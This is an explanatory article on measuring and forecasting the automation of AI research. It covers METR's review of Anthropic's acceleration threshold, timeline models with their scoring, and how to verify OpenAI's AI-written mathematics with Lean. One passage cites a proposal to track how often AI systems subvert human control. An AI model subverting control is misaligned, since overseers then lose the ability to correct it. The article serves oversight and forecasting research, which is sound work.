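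Anthropic also has to make this judgment, because its safety policy contains a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. The company meets the threshold if it sees or expects two years of progress in one year, measured against the pace without significant help from AI, and if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the baseline includes the fastest extended progress Anthropic made before AI contributed much, which makes it harder to reach a doubling by comparing against an unusually slow period. The company would also meet the threshold if it had a model that could replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost.

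In May 2026, before the investigation, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Besides criticising the weak staff survey, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up progress substantially before it fully automated research. The review covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but the objection looks prescient, because by October METR thought that progress had roughly doubled while human researchers were still directing the work.

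In August, Anthropic said publicly that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's private report was less definite. The central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought it was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a speedup above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from the private data and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

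Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. But the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8, so the answer depended far more on judgment than on the calculation.

On 10 November, the company said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had now met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones. This is consistent with the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, in which Anthropic said it did not think that model had met the threshold.

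Allowing for expectations is sensible because benchmark scores lag behind the research. By the time a new model's score shows faster progress, the researchers are already working on its successors. But a company's forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than its past results. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

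### What outsiders can and cannot check

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material, but it says the public still has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal. METR also says that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The missing evidence therefore may not all support a higher estimate.

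Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap and increase the risks that worried METR. This is a good reason to withhold the details of a training method, but a weaker one for withholding how much of the speed-up came from hiring or extra chips, if the company could state that without revealing how it used them.

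Outsiders can check some of METR's conclusions more easily than others. They can redraw the index chart and test whether a jump fits, as dprkay did, and they can compare Anthropic's public models with those of other companies. They can hardly check the 80% figure, and they cannot assess the analysis of bottlenecks.

METR also depends on companies for access. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect future access, and disclosed that a team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. Partway through the investigation, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics already doubted that METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. None of this shows that METR's conclusions are wrong,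 and METR published several findings that Anthropic had reason to dislike. But a second evaluator with similar access would make METR's conclusions easier to trust.

On the day METR's report came out, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks, including its position on the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated its position on the threshold in the filing but did not include the analysis.

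Regular measurements would be more useful than occasional investigations. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published in March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed that companies track, for example, what share of research spending goes to computing instead of people, how researchers divide their time, and how often AI systems subvert human control. They suggested companies could share the most sensitive figures only with outside auditors or key government officials.

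Two of these measures would help resolve disagreements about METR's report. Spending figures that separate experiments from training would show whether Anthropic's experiment compute had grown as much as Tadepalli assumes. Records of how researchers used to divide their time would make Kwa's estimate more reliable.

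## Turning the evidence into a dated forecast

Most of those records are still private, so anyone who wants a date for the automation of AI research has to work one out from time horizons, indexes and estimates of uplift. The procedure has eight steps:

1. Define the event so precisely that people who disagree about AI would agree on whether it had happened.
2. Choose a measure that should rise as the event gets closer.
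3. Fit a trend to past measurements.
4. Decide what value of the measure corresponds to the event.
5. Adjust for anything that could slow the trend down or speed it up.
6. Give probabilities for a range of dates.
7. Record the forecast, its conditions and who will judge it.
8. Score it when the date arrives.

The forecast date often depends more on how forecasters define the event, and which value on the trend they match to it, than on whether the trend will continue. Arguments about forecasts tend to centre on the last of these.

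### Defining the event

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, forecasts several milestones. The leading AI company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks.

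The definitions for coding and research describe choices that no company will face, so nobody can directly observe when they are met. Surveys can provide partial evidence. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use its newest models instead of GPT-5.2, an older one. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that the median answer was 40% of the team's staff or 30% of its computing power. These answers are guesses, and comparing the newest models with no AI at all would have been closer to the definition. But a company that repeated the question every few months could see whether the answer was approaching 100% of the staff.

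Company targets are usually vaguer. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set targets of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI has declared the first target met, under a loose definition. The second will be just as hard to check unless OpenAI says in advance what would count as missing it. For example, OpenAI could have its system attempt twenty unpublished research questions and let outside graders decide whether at least half of the resulting papers deserve acceptance.

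Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research thought this unlikely but gave the company some credit for making a prediction. It wished the prediction were more precise and included intermediate predictions, which would have let outsiders check along the way whether progress matched Anthropic's expectations.

### Extrapolating the time horizon

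If the doubling time stays constant, the calculation is short:

future horizon = present horizon × 2^(days elapsed / doubling time in days)

METR estimated in January 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. If horizons double every 196 days, close to the average since 2019, the best model in November 2026 should have a horizon of about 19 hours (1.86 doublings). If they double every 131 days, as they had since 2023, the horizon should be about 37 hours (2.79 doublings).

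That year is now over, and GPT-6 Astra's horizon is reportedly about a working week, so the faster trend's forecast was much closer. The match is only approximate because METR had switched to a harder suite of tasks by then.

After a year, the two trends are less than one doubling apart. Forecasters disagree far more about how long the horizon needs to be. In the original AI 2027 timelines model, one forecaster thought a month and a half would be enough for a superhuman coder, while Eli Lifland chose ten years to allow for the limitations of METR's tasks, an 80-fold difference, or more than six doublings. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut the required horizon from three years to one.

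The table extends both trends from Opus 4.5, counting a year of work as 2,000 hours.

| Horizon that would be enough | Date if horizons double every 131 days | Date if they double every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | November 2027 | November 2028 |
| 1 year | December 2028 | June 2030 |
| 3 years | July 2029 | May 2031 |
| 10 years | February 2030 | April 2032 |

Switching trends moves the date by one to two years. Switching from the lowest threshold to the highest moves it by more than two years on the faster trend and almost three and a half on the slower one. The AI 2027 forecasters also set their thresholds at 80% success. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon, so using the 80% horizon would make every date 15 to 22 months later. All these dates are for coding, and automating the rest of research could take longer.

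There may not be a threshold time horizon. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that a team can easily divide up a month-long project, though it can't usefully divide an hour of debugging. If long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, agents that consistently finish 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since dividing up a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. The AI Futures Project worries, conversely, that no finite horizon on METR's tasks would guarantee an Automated Coder.

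### Adjusting the trend and stating probabilities

The forecast also needs to be adjusted for the gap between benchmarks and real work. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. On the faster trend, a gap of this size would delay the dates by four to seven months, and Naam's 33-fold gap would delay them by almost 22 months.

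OpenAI's records are compatible with either view. In October its agents' 50% horizon was about one-eighteenth of a working week. But if OpenAI's time estimates are for experts who work ten times as fast as METR's newcomers, that horizon is equivalent to about half a week of a newcomer's work. Finding out whose working time OpenAI estimated would therefore improve this forecast more than another month of success rates.

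Progress could also speed up as AI takes over more research, or slow down if companies can't keep buying chips at the current pace. If the doubling time fell from 131 days to 65 and stayed there, the forecast date would be about half as far away.

A forecaster can turn the table into rough probabilities by giving its eight dates equal weight. Three of them fall before 2029, so the probability of a date before 2029 is about 38%, and the median is in late 2029. This method is crude, because the eight cases aren't equally likely and none allows for a long stall. But someone who disagrees with the result can say which row or column deserves more weight.

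### The model behind AI 2027

The original AI 2027 timelines model automated this kind of calculation. It drew most of its inputs at random from ranges the forecasters thought plausible, worked out a date, and repeated the process many times to produce a spread of dates. One of its two methods started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months.

The forecasters gave roughly 40% probability to doublings of constant length and roughly 40% to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve,

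months needed for *n* doublings = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) / 0.1

As *n* grows, 0.9^*n* shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 45 months, and the curve reaches an infinite horizon in less than four years.

| Horizon that would be enough | Wait with constant doublings | Wait with shrinking doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |

If each doubling takes less time than the last, the forecast dates come sooner and the choice of threshold matters much less. Raising the threshold 80-fold delays the date by 28 months if the doubling time is constant, but by only eight months on the superexponential trend.

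A computational physicist who writes as titotal criticized this curve in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025. The point at which the curve becomes infinite depends on the doubling time and the 10% figure, but not on how capable AI is at the start. A Reddit user showed how strange this is by setting the starting time horizon to 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

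titotal also objected that the forecasters had fixed the 10% figure without allowing for any uncertainty and had given little evidence for it. One of their arguments even pointed the wrong way. They had noted that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, and took this as support for a superexponential curve. But shorter delays squeeze the release dates together, which makes progress look faster than it is.

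Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, withdrew that argument and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They stood by their main conclusion that superhuman coders were a serious possibility by the end of 2027. An updated version of the model gave medians of 2029 and 2030, with a 25 to 40% chance by the end of 2027. Lifland thought the chance was above 10% even without the superexponential curve. He and Kokotajlo also argued that a useful model has to include important influences even when there are no good data on them. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* agrees with them on this point, and finds that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

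titotal was right about the curve. If a forecast hardly changes when its starting measurement shrinks by a factor of 60 billion, that measurement isn't what supports it. This weakens the case for the early date without showing that a later one is correct. The model's users were relying mostly on the forecasters' judgment about how growth would behave at long horizons, and a graph of simulated dates made that hard to see.

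### Replacing the horizon with uplift

The AI Futures Project released a new model at the end of December 2025. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported that the model forecast superintelligence in 2034 and that Kokotajlo's own estimate was now "around 2030". By April, his median for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

This model had 33 parameters, but its forecast was still extremely sensitive to how horizons grow. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, found that changing the one parameter that controls whether successive doublings take less time could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

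In August 2026 the AI Futures Project started giving most weight to coding uplift instead. A simplified version of the model uses only three numbers. Kokotajlo's medians for them were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and five months for "uplift minus 1" to double. The model subtracts 1 because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. "Uplift minus 1" therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table changes one number at a time.

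| Assumption changed | Date of the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| An uplift of 32 is needed | September 2028 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Today's uplift is only 1.04 | Spring 2030 |

Uncertainty about the threshold now moves the date by only a few months. The weak point is measuring uplift, as the lowest starting value shows. The 3.5-month doubling time comes from Anthropic staff surveys in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, after a correction for an unusually strong model. The 1.25 is a median from heavy users of Claude Code and the 4 is a geometric mean, so they aren't fully comparable.

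The project also extrapolated revenue and time horizons, and all three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each method, and the forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views.

Kokotajlo also checked the result against the AI 2027 scenario. By the project's estimate, real progress up to August had run at 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75% of that speed, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

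### The November 2026 forecasts

METR's report on Anthropic changed these forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, a speed-up that came five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even under the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been below 4%. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

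| Method | Date of the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the full model's runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

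The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most use data from Anthropic and several depend on METR's estimate or the staff polls. The February date is the most fragile because it comes from discarding more than 96% of the simulated futures and treating the rest as the only possibilities.

A surprising measurement can mean that the world is moving fast, that the model was wrong, or that the measurement is off. Suppose a forecaster had trusted the model's 4%, and that METR was five times as likely to report what it did if the speed-up really was that large than if it wasn't. The probability of such a speed-up would then rise to 0.04 × 5 / (0.04 × 5 + 0.96), or about 17%. Keeping only the model runs that match the measurement treats it as 100%. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no strong conclusions. Its failure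 gives them good reason to trust it less and to doubt its forecast for the following three months.

Tadepalli thinks people have changed their forecasts too quickly. If AI made each researcher's work seven times as fast, a figure used to explain METR's result, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers rather than give up its best models. Under the same assumptions, the answers from OpenAI's researchers imply a speedup of about 1.3. That comparison is with an older AI at a different company, so 1.3 is probably too low for the full effect of AI at Anthropic, and Tadepalli also expects the true figure to be higher. But these differences don't easily account for the gap between 1.3 and 7.

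Google DeepMind's recovery is another reason for doubt. If stronger internal models gave a company a decisive research lead, DeepMind should have fallen further behind in 2026, but its public models have caught up. Tadepalli also distinguishes automated AI research from AI that outperforms experts at everything. METR investigated AI research, and progress in other fields may depend on data that a laboratory can't generate itself.

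Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### METR's simpler model

Kwa's alternative, from February 2026, has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. Its two equations are

growth of *S* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^*α* · *C*^*ζ* · *S*^(1−*β*)

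*f* = *σ*(*v* · (log(*C* · *S*) − log *E*))

*S* is how efficiently software uses computing power, *L* is human labour, *C* is computing power, and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so when *f* reaches 90%, each remaining task gets ten times as much human labour. The exponents *α* and *ζ* set how much labour and computing power contribute, and *β* sets how quickly improvements get harder to find.

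In the second equation, *σ* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 towards 1. *C* · *S* is "effective compute", which grows with more chips or better software, and *E* is the amount needed to automate half the tasks. The parameter *v* sets how steeply automation rises with effective compute.

A hand calculation gives an approximate date. With 1/*v* set at 3, near the middle of Kwa's range, going from 50% to 99% automation takes about a millionfold increase in effective compute. Kwa assumes that in January 2026 software was improving fivefold a year and computing power was growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes 5.4 years, until mid-2031. The full model also includes slower growth in chips after 2029, the growing difficulty of improving software, and the extra speed from automation. Its median date for 99% automation is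 2032.

Several of its assumptions deliberately favour later dates. It assumes that AI never automates the last of the tasks, and that extra work on automated tasks can't replace work on the others. Even so, most simulations show research output rising at least 300-fold by 2035. Unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it, dates after 2036 require both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns.

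The inputs are educated guesses, and Kwa spent only about 15 hours building the model and writing it up. Kwa thinks testing the model against earlier years is probably impossible, because AI had automated so little research before 2025. The model's main advantage is that readers can see what drives the date. Someone who thinks software progress has doubled since February can change that number and rerun the model.

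### Apple-picking

Tom Cunningham's "apple-picking" model gives a reason to expect less from partial automation. It compares an AI agent to a fast picker who can reach only the lower branches, and people to slower pickers who can reach higher. The agent quickly makes the easy improvements and then stalls. One agent may achieve as much as a person does in a week, but a second adds little because the first has already made the improvements that agents can make.

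Each new model can make harder improvements than the last, which brings a burst of progress. Companies release models so often that these bursts can look like a smooth trend. Each human discovery also opens up new easy improvements for agents to make.

METR's speedrun results fit this pattern. So does an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in March 2026, in which an agent tried about 700 changes to a small training program in two days. It found about 20 that worked, which together made training about 11% faster. Karpathy confirmed that the gains were real but didn't consider the work groundbreaking.

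The apple-picking model doesn't give a date, but it changes how to read the others. If it is right, most of the thousands or millions of artificial researchers in Davidson's scenario would add little until a better AI model arrived, because the problems within their reach would already have been solved. The argument stops applying once AI can solve every problem that people can, and nobody knows how many model generations away that is.

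| Model | What it extrapolates | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 timelines model, updated in June 2025 | Mainly time horizons and benchmarks | Superhuman coder | 2029 to 2030 |
| AI Futures Project's simple uplift model, August 2026 | Coding uplift | Automated Coder | 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Several measures, mostly from Anthropic | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |
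| METR's simpler model, February 2026 | Effective compute | 99% of AI research tasks automated | 2032 |
| Apple-picking | Nothing | None | None |

### Slow change outside the laboratory

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a different reason to expect gradual change. It treats inventing a technology, turning it into useful products and getting people to rely on it as separate steps. Organisations have to rearrange their work around a new technology, as factories did with electricity, and that can take decades. In fields where mistakes are dangerous or success is hard to verify, people also have good reason to move slowly.

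Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, made a similar argument in January 2026. He said that the real world's enormous inertia would delay any complete transformation of society, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*.

Slow adoption is a strong reason to expect gradual change in hospitals and courts, but it applies much less to AI companies, which build the tools and use them first. The difficulty of verifying research could slow automation even inside those companies, and agents' failures on open-ended questions support this argument. A forecaster could therefore expect automated AI research in 2029 and only modest changes in most other jobs by then, without contradiction. Forecasts of "transformative AI" can't be compared unless forecasters specify whether they mean automated AI research or widespread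 change in other jobs.

### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. The Brier score counts the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then squares the difference from the stated probability. Lower scores are better. For a forecast of 80%:

- If the event happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- If it doesn't happen, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

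A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a Brier score of 0.21 by saying 70%, and a worse score of 0.30 by saying 100%. If the rule only checked which side of 50% a forecast fell on, exaggerating in this way would not change their score.

In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. Less than two months later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least some of the time. With ten months left in the year, Cotra decided 24 hours was much too low and guessed more than 100.

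Splitting the January forecast into yes-or-no questions makes it possible to score. Cotra gave a 20% chance that the horizon would exceed 40 hours, so her squared error would be 0.64 if it does and 0.04 if it doesn't. September's GPT-6 Astra was already close to 40 hours. If the best horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, as it has recently, it would reach roughly 80 hours by the end of December. January's median would then be too low by a factor of more than three, and March's guess would be too high. METR has changed its tasks, so the final comparison will need some judgment.

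### How earlier forecasts turned out

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and might write essentially all of it within twelve. Nobody counts all the world's code, but Anthropic's figure for its own code in June 2026, three months after the later deadline, was "more than 80%". The twelve-month prediction was therefore too fast even at a company that builds coding agents. That figure doesn't show whether Anthropic had passed 90% by September 2025.

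Sceptical forecasts have also been wrong. In 2024 one of Owen's interviewees put the upper limit on productivity gains at 50%, but by mid-2026 even Rush's cautious reading of Anthropic's data implied a gain of about 60% for a single researcher.

Greenblatt's record shows that even a careful forecaster can underestimate AI progress. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his chance of fully automated AI research before 2028 because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast, and he thought most paths to it would now require a trend-breaking breakthrough. In 2026 he admitted a large error about software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. He had expected AI's time horizon on them to be about four times as long as on METR's task suite, but it was around 20 times as long. He then raised his estimate of how fast AI would progress that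 year.

| Forecast | Evidence since | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025: essentially all code within a year | More than 80% at Anthropic after 15 months | Too fast |
| AI 2027, April 2025: the scenario's pace | 70 to 90% of that pace by August 2026 | Too fast |
| Owen's interviewee, 2024: a gain of 50% at the very most | About 60% on a cautious estimate | Too slow |
| Greenblatt: a fourfold longer horizon on easily checked tasks | About 20-fold | Too slow |
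| Cotra, January 2026: 24 hours by the end of the year | About a working week by the autumn | Too slow |

These five were chosen because their errors are clear, so they don't show how often forecasters err in each direction. A fair comparison would need every forecast a person made, including the dull ones that came true.

Forecasters have also changed their minds repeatedly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how expected dates moved closer when reasoning models appeared in late 2024, further away during 2025, and closer again in early 2026, while AI steadily became more useful. Forecasts should change with the evidence, but a well-calibrated forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next change. Someone who expects to be more alarmed after the next model release should raise their probability now. Zvi criticizes the reaction to METR's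 report for this reason, arguing that public statements from Anthropic and OpenAI had given people reason to update months earlier.

The newest forecasts will be easier to score because they have dates and numbers. If Top-Expert-Dominating AI doesn't arrive before 2028, the Brier score will be 0.42 for a 65% forecast and 0.0025 for a 5% forecast. If it does arrive, the scores will be 0.12 and 0.90. But Lifland and colleagues' forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If companies or governments do slow development, someone will have to decide whether that condition still holds, and it would be better to agree now on how to decide than to wait until January 2028.

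## Checking an announced breakthrough

Forecasters often move their dates when a company announces a breakthrough, sometimes before anyone outside the company has examined it. Much of that examination needs no special access. Seven questions cover most claims that AI has made a discovery or done an engineer's job:

1. What exactly did the AI produce?
2. Who or what verified it?
3. How many attempts lie behind the success?
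4. What did people contribute?
5. Was the result already known, and whose earlier work does it use?
6. Who gains from the announcement?
7. Does the success carry over to other work?

OpenAI's October 2026 release of mathematics is a good case for trying out these questions because the company disclosed enough to answer most of them at least partly. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The major proofs stand, and the remaining disputes are about how the model produced them, who deserves credit, and what the results imply about other kinds of work.

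### What the model produced

The manuscripts far outnumber the problems solved. OpenAI sorted the 722 manuscripts into 372 families, each of which can hold a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share of problems fully solved at 63%, or about 234, with special cases solved in another 27%.

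The most famous result in the release was a partial one about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none of them has a real part above 7/8, whereas mathematicians had previously excluded only a thin, narrowing region. Less than seven weeks later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the whole hypothesis with Claude's help.

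The manuscripts also vary in how much they explain. OpenAI calls them raw research data, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The mathematician Melissa Lee wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. A proof can be correct even if specialists can't follow it, but they will struggle to build on it.

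Sometimes the dispute is over how to describe a result. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. The computer-checkable code came out in November, when a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof. OpenAI had described the result as part of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize each. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the problem's official description excludes proofs that show only the existence of some limiting theory, without establishing its main properties. It also objects that OpenAI's press release announced results about the Standard Model of particle physics, while the material published in November covered only pure Yang–Mills theory. Neither objection casts doubt on the theorem, but both are reasons to read it before repeating the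 press release.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematicians used to rely on referees to check proofs. When Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that nobody can stack spheres more tightly than a greengrocer stacks oranges, twelve referees spent four years on it and ended up "99% sure" it was correct. Hales then led a project from 2003 to 2014 to check every step by computer, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*.

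Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs, makes this kind of checking routine. One large part of Lean translates what the author wrote into a very simple logical language. A small program called the kernel then checks each step of the translated proof. The kernel doesn't depend on the author being competent or honest, so it can check an AI's proof as strictly as a person's. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

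If the kernel accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the axioms. The kernel cannot tell whether the formal statement means what its author intended. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, the advice is to ask four things about Lean code, especially if an AI wrote it:

- Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
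- Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without an error?
- Does the code prove exactly that statement, without extra assumptions?
- Does it exploit a bug in Lean?

Buzzard's example of a bad statement is a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The real theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. The Lean version leaves out "positive", and Lean's natural numbers include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes it false. This mistake is harmless because Lean would reject any proof of a false statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the statement accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, Lean would accept a very short proof, because no number meets both conditions, but that proof would not establish Fermat's theorem.

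Around 45% of OpenAI's papers came with some Lean code. But for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered more. Excluding all the cases where the main theorem is missing leaves roughly 40% of the papers, close to the 42% that Leech and colleagues count as having a complete certificate.

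Some statements are much harder to check than others. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to about 17 million lines, far too many for anyone to read, but its statement relies on a one-line definition that was already in Mathlib, Lean's library of carefully checked mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, a comparison tool confirmed that the code proves that statement, and every version of the kernel accepted it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran some of these checks, put the chance of a hidden problem at approximately zero.

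The company Axiom, by contrast, had to define many exotic objects before it could state the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The definitions take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. The strongest evidence that the theorem was stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it, because a mistake in one of the definitions would probably have made the statement false, and then no proof would have compiled.

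Just compiling a formal proof can require a powerful computer. Buzzard's ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line formalisation of a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he would not vouch for the work until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

The mistakes in the release were in papers without Lean code. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of these papers because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others had taken from it. OpenAI also repaired fourteen more. Errors can spread because the papers build on one another. For example, the proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions depends on two other papers in the release. Sutherland expected most of the unformalised results to be correct or fixable,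 but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

A headline about withdrawn papers could still mislead, since the three are 0.4% of the total.

### How many attempts, and how much help

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published solutions or progress on about 9% of them, or about 6% counting only complete solutions. These figures may understate the model's success rate. OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the model may have solved other problems too.

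Disclosing the 4,000 was still valuable, because nobody can estimate a success rate from the successes alone. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems as well. That would show whether the model fails mostly on particular subjects or on problems that need a long chain of new ideas.

Counting failed attempts also raises the cost. OpenAI says that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt used as much computing as a successful one, each of the 372 problems took about 32 hours, or roughly $1,000 to $11,000. That is more than ten times the advertised cost, but still very cheap for a problem that people had failed to solve for decades.

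People seem to have contributed little to most of the proofs. OpenAI says that most results came from one fixed procedure. The few exceptions include the work on the zeta function, whose write-up people edited for readability. The standard prompt, quoted in thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, told the model to present a full solution even if the problem was "open". Sutherland argues in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that nobody should treat claims about solving problems from a single prompt as verified until others can use the model to repeat them. That is a fair point about how autonomous the model was, but whether the proofs are correct doesn't depend on how the model arrived at them.

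OpenAI has also left unclear who chose the questions. Several mathematicians suggested that the model had posed some of them itself, because they doubted that anyone at the company would have thought of questions so specialised or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked. If the mathematicians are right, the release is evidence about AI's ability to choose research questions as well as answer them. In other tests, agents have done poorly at the kind of judgment that choosing questions requires.

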